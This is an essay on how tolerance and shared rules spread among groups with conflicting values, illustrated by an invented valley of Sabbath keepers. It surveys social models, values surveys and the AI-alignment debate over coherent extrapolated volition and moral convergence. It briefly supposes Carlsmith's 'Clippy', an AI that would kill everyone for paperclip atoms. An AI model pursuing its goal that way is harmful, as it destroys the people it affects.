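| Chance of copying the trait | Runs that clustered and then became diverse |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 15% | 59% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 30% | 91% |
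| 40% | 100% |

Bruner gives religion as an example of a permanent or semi-permanent trait, so the valley probably belongs near the top of this table. Even the successful runs would disappoint both communities, because one side would have to adopt the other's calendar, or both would have to adopt a new one, before diversity returned. Their descendants might later tolerate many calendars, but the keepers are unlikely to accept losing the Sabbath so that their great-grandchildren can be tolerant.

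Based on the model, Bruner suggests that a few similar people could improve an existing agreement by trying a better form of cooperation among themselves while following the old rules with everyone else. This way, they avoid the losses of trusting people who aren't ready, and others may copy them if they do well. In the valley, six families from both banks who already trust each other could share a barn and agree on when it must be quiet, without waiting for the council.

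### How one rule spreads

Bruner's people want a good catch and have no opinion about what is just. In *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, Gaus (2018) considers people who have such opinions and therefore disagree about which rule everyone should follow. Suppose a keeper and a neighbour favour different rules for sharing the dam. The keeper ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and his ranking depends on how much he cares about having a common rule.

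| Outcome | If he would rather go his own way | If he would rather reconcile |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the keeper's rule | 4 | 4 |
| Both follow the neighbour's rule | 1 | 3 |
| Each follows his own rule | 3 | 2 |
| Each follows the other's rule | 2 | 1 |

If both men rank the outcomes as in the middle column, each follows his own rule whatever the other does, and each thinks the other is behaving unjustly. If both rank them as in the last column, they can settle on either rule, and neither will want to abandon it alone, though they still disagree about which rule is more just. Gaus argues that people are more likely to reconcile if they think of justice as something they can achieve only together, and if the other side's rule isn't too far from their own.

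A common rule becomes more attractive as more people follow it, so one rule can sweep through a population and win over even people who strongly preferred another. Gaus reports that diversity sometimes makes this more likely. An invented case shows how. Suppose each of the valley's hundred adults will adopt a rule once enough others have:

- If everyone waits for ten others, nobody starts.
- If one person needs nobody else, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to ninety-nine, everyone eventually joins.
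- If forty people need between none and thirty-nine others, and the remaining sixty each need at least fifty, the rule stops spreading at forty.

Gaus agrees that polarisation can block reconciliation. He suggests that communities could share some basic rules and leave others to smaller networks. The keepers and the neighbours, for example, might share rules about theft but not about the Sabbath. He expects hostility and contempt for the law when a majority in a national state tries to enact its own controversial idea of justice.

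The rule that spreads need not be a pluralist one. Gaus assumes that each person has a limit beyond which no common rule is worth having. A neighbour who would rather have no agreement than a compulsory Sabbath will never join it, but one who dislikes it only slightly more than the quarrel might give in once most of the valley has. Gaus also argues in *Self-organizing moral systems* (2018) that people disagree about how much reconciliation justice requires, so the keepers may feel less obliged to compromise than the neighbours do.

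People can also separate instead of reconciling. In a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, households of two kinds move whenever more than half of their neighbours are of the other kind. Every household would be content with an even mixture, but the two kinds end up living mostly apart. If keepers and neighbours sorted themselves between the two banks, separate calendars would be easier to run, but there would be fewer mixed crews and fewer friendships between the groups to protect the agreement when somebody attacked it.

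### Why liberal values have spread

The largest body of evidence on changing values is the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in many countries since 1981. Its founder, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, found that as countries industrialise, people move from traditional to more secular values. As the economy shifts towards services and knowledge, they put less weight on survival and more on self-expression, which in his measure includes greater acceptance of homosexuality. He argued that people who grow up without worrying about food or safety are freer to care about other things, and that they keep these priorities as adults. A society's values would then change mostly as younger generations replace older ones. If he was right, two decades of good harvests might increase tolerance in the valley more than anything the elder tells the adults.

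Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analysed the surveys from 1981 to 2022 and found that countries' values had grown further apart overall. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries with similar incomes held similar values, which fits Inglehart's account. But nearby countries had also become more alike, which suggests that people copy their neighbours or put pressure on them.

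In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse see a broad movement towards liberal democratic values over the last few centuries and offer three explanations for it:

- It was one big wave that could easily have gone differently. If China had industrialised first, or Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be less individualistic or more authoritarian.
- Modern economies favour liberal and egalitarian values, perhaps because societies that hold them do better economically.
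- Globalisation rewards conformity, because countries with similar values find it easier to trade and avoid war.

They also give examples of pressure changing what people believe. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Many countries also abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. A rule that people first obey out of fear can become one their grandchildren believe in, much as Rawls hoped. But the Mormon case is an awkward model for pluralism, because the government was stopping a minority from living by its own values.

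MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that any of these explanations gives much reason to expect the trend to continue. Their clearest reason is that if advanced AI does all the useful work, human labour will have no economic value, and a society may no longer do better by being liberal. The same change would weaken the argument from trade, since a keeper whose machines can make every kind of basket gains nothing from his neighbour's skill. Tolerance could still outlast its economic causes by a generation if Inglehart is right that people keep the priorities they formed when young, and perhaps longer if parents and schools continued to teach it. Machines that made everyone secure might even strengthen it. But tolerance would lose the protection it has in the models of trade, where each side needs the other.

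Another possible driver is status. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the long-term future, argued in an online comment that morality is in large part a status game, meaning that people adopt and display values partly to gain the respect of others. He thinks people mostly ignore this because admitting it would lower their status. He gives no measurements, and it is hard to test how large a part status plays when people have a reason to hide their motives, perhaps even from themselves.

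Better evidence supports the narrower claim that popular people can change what others do. Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow (2016) studied 56 middle schools in New Jersey. In half the schools, a small group of randomly chosen students campaigned publicly against bullying and other conflict. Disciplinary reports of conflict fell by about 30 percent compared with the other schools, and the campaign worked best when the group included more of the students who received the most attention from their peers. The students were discouraging behaviour that few people would defend in public, which is easier than persuading a congregation to tolerate something it considers a sin.

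If people do copy the values of those with high status, the spread of tolerance depends heavily on what a congregation admires. A young keeper can gain status by helping a neighbour with his hay if his congregation respects generosity. If it respects zeal, he can gain more by refusing to sit next to the neighbour, and anyone who wants to look more devout then has to refuse to trade with the neighbour.

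## Whether reflection would lead everyone to pluralism

People can become tolerant without much reasoning, by copying an admired elder or getting used to a mixed bridge crew. The keepers and the neighbours might also become tolerant by thinking harder. Perhaps they fail to agree on a rule only because they know too little, reason carelessly or have never fully worked out what their own principles imply. Without those faults, they might settle on the same procedural principle, even if the keepers still wanted the whole valley to rest on the Sabbath.

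Nobody can test whether reflection would lead everyone to pluralism. But people who worry about advanced AI have argued about the answer, because they want to know what a machine far more capable than humans should do for people who disagree with one another.

### Agreeing before anyone knows the answer

The debate began with a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, described in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. An AI would do what people now alive would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would act only where most of them would then want the same thing. For example, if nearly everyone would want to stay alive but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings.

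Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what she would want if she were better informed. For example, if a friend asks for orange juice but the refrigerator contains only lemonade, you bring her the lemonade because you expect she would ask for it if she knew there was no orange juice.

Yudkowsky hoped that people could agree on this ideal while disagreeing about values. Two honest scientists can disagree about the mass of an electron and still agree that experiments should settle it. Arbital adds that such an agreement is easier to reach before the machine has given an answer.

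The keepers and the neighbours might both accept these terms, because each side expects the answer to favour it. A keeper expects that anyone who knew everything would know that God commands rest, and his neighbour expects that such a person would know God doesn't. At least one of them will be disappointed. If their extrapolated wishes still conflicted, the machine would presumably do nothing about the Sabbath, and a keeper could complain that this gives the neighbours what they wanted.

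Arbital describes a similar problem with the ancient Greeks. If they had built such a machine and looked at its answer, the lack of glorious deaths in battle might have horrified them into overruling it. If they had promised not to look, they could have missed a fault that destroyed their world. Arbital suggests letting one person see the answer and say only "proceed" or "stop". That limits the temptation to interfere but doesn't give the losing side a reason to accept the result.

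### A dispute about fingerprints

The AI researcher Nate Soares wrote *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* in 2022 to answer people who ask whether a small group should have so much control over the future. He thinks whoever first builds AI with general, human-like abilities may have to use it to stop others from destroying the world with theirs. In his view, they should not then make their own morals permanent, any more than the Romans should have. They should leave decisions about morality to a process that lets moral views develop.

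Soares writes that if they do this properly, the outcome should be the same whoever is in charge, because the process should end in a "path-independent attractor-well". An attractor is a state that a process tends towards from many starting points. In a footnote, Soares guesses that extrapolating his own volition would give the same or nearly the same result as extrapolating everyone's, perhaps because his better-informed self would choose to consult everyone.

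That footnote comes close to claiming that reflection leads to a shared procedure. Soares writes that his extrapolated volition includes concern for fairness and for humanity's ability to choose its own future. But he already argues in the post that no small group should directly decide how the future goes, and someone who wants others to have a say may well still want that after learning more. His example doesn't show that reflection would lead the preacher to start wanting it.

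The main critic in the comments called the claim about a single attractor "literally false". The critic later explained that the trouble arises even before anyone compares different people, because there are many ways to extrapolate the same person. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone has to choose a method for extrapolating people's values.
2. Different methods lead to different results.
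3. People can judge the methods only by their own standards for good reflection.
4. Those standards are themselves preferences.
5. So no choice of method is neutral between values.

The critic used an image from Scott Alexander, who compared moral systems to railway lines that share a stretch of track. A person who wants as much happiness as possible and a person who obeys God's commandments can agree on many everyday questions, such as those about theft and murder. Beyond those questions their answers diverge, as the lines do after the last shared station, and neither system is the neutral way to continue.

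This didn't worry the critic, who thought that several methods might be about equally good and that some would be bad. The critic accepted that a good method would reflect whoever picked it.

A defender of Soares's post gave several reasons to expect less conflict. Human brains are very similar, and people have already converged a lot on morality in conditions unlike those in which humans evolved. The defender expected reflective people to agree on whether slavery is wrong. Many preferences, such as chocolate or vanilla ice cream, concern a person's own life. People don't need to agree on these, and in a universe with plenty of resources they can live in different ways. Negotiation and trade can also produce good compromises between conflicting values.

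Only the points about similar minds and past convergence are reasons to think that reflection itself would bring people together. The other two are that people can live differently or strike a bargain, which is roughly what the keepers would have to be persuaded to accept. A commenter on the Arbital page made the related objection that abundance can satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives, but many people also have preferences about what happens in the world, and satisfying those takes resources that others want for something else. The keepers' wish for a valley at rest is a preference of this kind.

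The defender also discussed a Catholic and a hedonic utilitarian, who wants the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. Their ideal worlds are very different, but the defender didn't expect this to make their extrapolated wishes clash, believing that Catholicism is false and that a Catholic who thought clearly enough would abandon it. Whether or not this prediction is right, a Catholic who heard it would have an excellent reason to reject the procedure. It is harder to get everyone to agree to reflection in advance when people are more confident about where it leads and say so.

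This dispute rests on a disagreement about what people are unsure of when they are unsure about morality. The defender compared morality to the rules of chess, which two people can discuss even if one of them is mistaken about them. The critic replied that someone unsure about chess can look up the rules, but someone unsure whether fish suffering matters could learn everything about fish and still be unsure, because part of the question is how to interpret her own conflicting reactions. If the critic is right, there may be several equally good answers to what a particular keeper would want if he knew more.

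Another commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that if people recoil from every extreme their principles lead to, they have at least converged on avoiding extremes. A keeper and a neighbour who both disliked a world run on one principle might agree to leave room for others. But the preacher may think for a very long time about a valley completely at rest and find it more beautiful as he does.

### Whether an acceptable rule has to be neutral

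The critic's argument is convincing if "neutral" means free of values, and the defender agreed that no method is neutral in that sense. But a method could still be acceptable to everyone. Suppose each community scores some procedures by its own standards, as in these invented figures.

| Procedure | Keepers | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A vote of the whole valley | 9 | 2 |
| A judge from a town that keeps the Sabbath | 7 | 5 |
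| A judge from a town that doesn't | 5 | 7 |
| Drawing lots for control of the valley | 3 | 3 |
| No agreement | 4 | 4 |

Both communities would rather have either judge than no agreement, although neither judge is neutral. Both refuse to draw lots, which would treat them exactly alike. So neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to be acceptable to everyone.

The lack of neutrality is still a problem because the two sides disagree about which judge to choose. They could use another procedure to choose one, but they would have to agree on that procedure too. In practice, the side with less to lose by walking away will probably get the judge it prefers.

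People can also accept a procedure because they are weak. Suppose the keepers become so strong that having no agreement is worth 8 to them and only 1 to the neighbours. Now the vote is the only procedure that both sides prefer to no agreement, and it will give the valley a compulsory Sabbath. Even perfectly informed neighbours might accept the vote. So showing that everyone would agree to a procedure after reflection doesn't show that they would agree to pluralism.

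Coherent extrapolated volition itself requires choices of this kind, starting with whose wishes to extrapolate. Arbital proposes everyone now alive, partly because it is a simple boundary that people could agree on without a fight. The commenter who raised the point about resources listed several options, including equal weight for every living human, for all creatures whose wishes a machine could extrapolate, or for everyone who has ever lived. A rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence. The commenter thought that none of these options stands out enough to end the argument. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of many researchers, investors and regulators, which seems a poor way to prevent conflict over AI.

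The rules for bargaining matter as much. Suppose that if talks fail, a lottery with equal chances for everyone picks a dictator. Suppose also that 99 percent of people would create a good future, while 1 percent would create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as the good future is good. If a good future is worth 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of the 99 percent. They would do slightly better to hand the 1 percent the entire future in return for a promise of no harm. Yudkowsky credits this objection to Thomas Cederborg and accepts it as sufficient reason not to start from such a lottery.

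Yudkowsky also considers what to do if most of humanity turned out to be selfish even after reflection, and would happily let people own artificial minds as slaves. As a safeguard, he suggests a veto based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the result were vetoed, the machine would start again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If the second result were vetoed too, the machine would shut down.

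This resembles Rawls's view that an intolerant sect has no grounds for complaint when others refuse to tolerate it. It's a reasonable safeguard, but the designers exclude the least considerate wishes and give themselves the power to stop the process, so they don't rely on reflection alone to make people considerate.

### Walkers who part slowly

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would make people's values converge. They accept that people with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these things are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters in a life and someone who thinks that only getting what one wants matters will both want to cure diseases. Once the diseases are gone and technology can shape lives much more precisely, the first may favour a state of undifferentiated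 bliss in which people hardly want anything, which the second may find almost worthless.

They add that people today have reasons to conform to the society around them, as the Mormons did over polygamy, and have so far done very little moral reflection. They compare people to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres, the walkers are still close together whichever way each went, but after a hundred miles, even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. If their directions differ by 10 degrees, for instance, they are less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres and more than 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

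The comparison assumes that the walkers are on open ground, where the terrain doesn't steer them toward the same place. If Soares is right about the attractor, people who start far apart could still converge, like walkers on slopes that all lead down to the same river. So the comparison shows why present agreement is weak evidence for convergence, but it can't show that people would diverge.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give another argument that there is no such slope. If there is an objectively correct morality, they expect it to strike most people as very strange, so people might discover it and not want to act on it. If there isn't, people can only follow the kind of reflection they endorse, and they may disagree about how to resolve contradictions in their preferences, how much weight to give their first intuitions against a simple theory, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far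 from their present views they are willing to go.

People may also limit what they are willing to reflect on. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. The Sabbath keepers might likewise ask a brilliant machine only how best to observe the Sabbath.

These reasons seem to count less against agreement on procedures than against agreement on values. The keepers want peace for praying and the neighbours want it for farming, so their agreement on a rule may rest on a shared instrumental good. But while curing a disease removes a shared goal, people whose values move further apart still need a rule. They may need it even more, as long as each side can still help or harm the other.

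A person can hold a value alone, but a rule for settling disputes is of little use unless others follow it. Two people looking for such a rule therefore have a reason to settle on the same one. That reason doesn't determine which rule they choose, and if one of them is powerful enough to impose a rule, he has no need to ask what the other wants.

Agreement about values also has to be more exact than agreement about a procedure. The Forethought essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best, and each one's ideal future could then lack most of what the other values. But people can agree on a procedure that is nobody's ideal, as long as each side prefers it to having none.

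So people who thought longer might plausibly settle on a common procedure even as their values moved further apart. This is most likely if they continue to depend on each other. The argument doesn't single out pluralism, because the common procedure could instead be a majority vote or a strong judge. People would also still differ over how to reflect. For example, a keeper who won't question the commandment may never consider a procedure that could overrule it.

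### Different ideas of good reasoning

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, the forum version of their paper, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues base their picture of society as a quilt on rejecting what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. This is the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would end up with the same correct beliefs, values or plans.

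Leibo and colleagues say the assumption that reflection would lead people to agree is like Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replace that axiom get a different geometry that is just as consistent, and which one is useful depends on whether the surface is flat or curved. Similarly, a theory of AI safety can treat disagreement as permanent. The comparison is imperfect because whether people would agree is a question of fact, not a choice for theorists. Leibo and colleagues partly grant this, since they want researchers to study convergence instead of assuming it. They point out that many disagreements have survived more education, information and time to think. This evidence comes from ordinary people with ordinary lifespans, so it can't refute a claim about ideal conditions, but neither side has evidence from such conditions.

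Their more worrying argument is that communities have different standards for reasoning. Some people settle questions by repeated tests, and others by sacred texts, by the wisdom of elders or by talking until everyone agrees. To reason better by their own standards, the keepers may read scripture more closely, while the neighbours may keep better records of the harvest. This threatens agreement on procedures as much as agreement on values, since the two sides can't agree on what counts as having thought the matter through.

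Leibo and colleagues also think that conventions and institutions help cause people's values. If so, where people reflect will affect what they conclude. A keeper who thinks about the Sabbath for ten years while serving on the bridge committee may end up with different views from his brother, who thinks about it in the prayer house.

Some readers objected in the comments. One wrote that coherent extrapolated volition never required people to agree, because it acts only where their values already cohere. The authors answered that someone has to measure whether values cohere, and will do so with the concepts of a particular culture. To people from another culture, the result would look just like forced agreement. This is a fair warning about any machine that someone might actually build, but it also applies to the institutions the authors favour, since judges and legislators rely on the concepts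 of a particular culture too.

Another reader was drawn to the quilt but thought some practices are simply atrocities, and would oppose communities that considered them essential to their culture. The authors leave some room for this view, since they say arrangements for coexistence often rely on wide condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. But they regard that condemnation as a product of history rather than a timeless truth.

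A third reader proposed judging outcomes by whether people are happier with them in hindsight than they would have been with other outcomes. The authors replied that people can't coordinate around something they will know only afterwards. The reader answered that this test could still help people choose between paths that are equally good for coordination. The authors' objection would also apply if someone asked the keepers to obey today what they would believe after a thousand years of thought, because the keepers would have only other people's guesses about those beliefs.

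### Tolerance as one of the values people start with

Reflection doesn't have to produce tolerance if people are already tolerant when they begin. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that human values already include views about how to treat those whose values differ. Clippy is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and it would kill everyone to get their atoms. Carlsmith notes that a powerful utilitarian might do the same to turn all matter into the most efficient possible form of pleasure. He uses "nice" to mean giving other people's preferences some weight for their own sake.

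Carlsmith imagines a sect of people who are kind and law-abiding and who spend their money on paperclips, which they stack neatly in their garages. Most people would find this a waste, but a liberal would leave the sect alone unless it broke laws or hurt anyone. Carlsmith calls wishes about what others do within their own space "meddling preferences", which are much like the keepers' external preferences. He also thinks that someone who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers, with the power to take it over, should probably leave it mostly alone, even if they cared much more about fun than about paperclips.

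This tolerance has limits. For example, nobody may torture people, even in private. It also leaves hard questions open, including when something counts as someone's own, a question the keepers and the miller face.

Carlsmith expressly doesn't claim that this ethic is so natural that a great many agents would converge on it. His view therefore fits well with the critic's. A procedure that makes room for others reflects the values of people who want to make room for others. An elder who thinks it wrong to force anyone to rest may, on reflection, come to apply that value more consistently. But a preacher with no such value could correct all his factual mistakes and still want one calendar for everybody.

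In the next essay in his series, Carlsmith says that tolerance isn't enough to answer worries about controlling future values. He discusses *The Abolition of Man*, in which C. S. Lewis feared that one generation would gain the power to decide what all later ones care about. Even if everyone alive took part in that decision, they would be far fewer than the people it affected. Coherent extrapolated volition has the same problem because it starts from the preferences of people alive now.

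Lewis thought that the power to shape future people's values would be tyranny unless an objective morality guided it. Carlsmith disagrees, arguing that creating someone who will love joy rather than paperclips is different from breaking into a person's house and altering her brain against her will. The new person can be as free as anyone else, even if her creator foresaw what she would choose.

But Carlsmith admits that people can't always limit their influence on others to what those others would endorse, because a very young child has no settled point of view to consult. A keeper can't find out what his newborn daughter would want after perfect reflection and raise her that way. If he teaches her that everyone in the valley must keep the Sabbath, she may reflect all her life and be glad he did, but she might have been just as glad if a family across the river had taught her the opposite.
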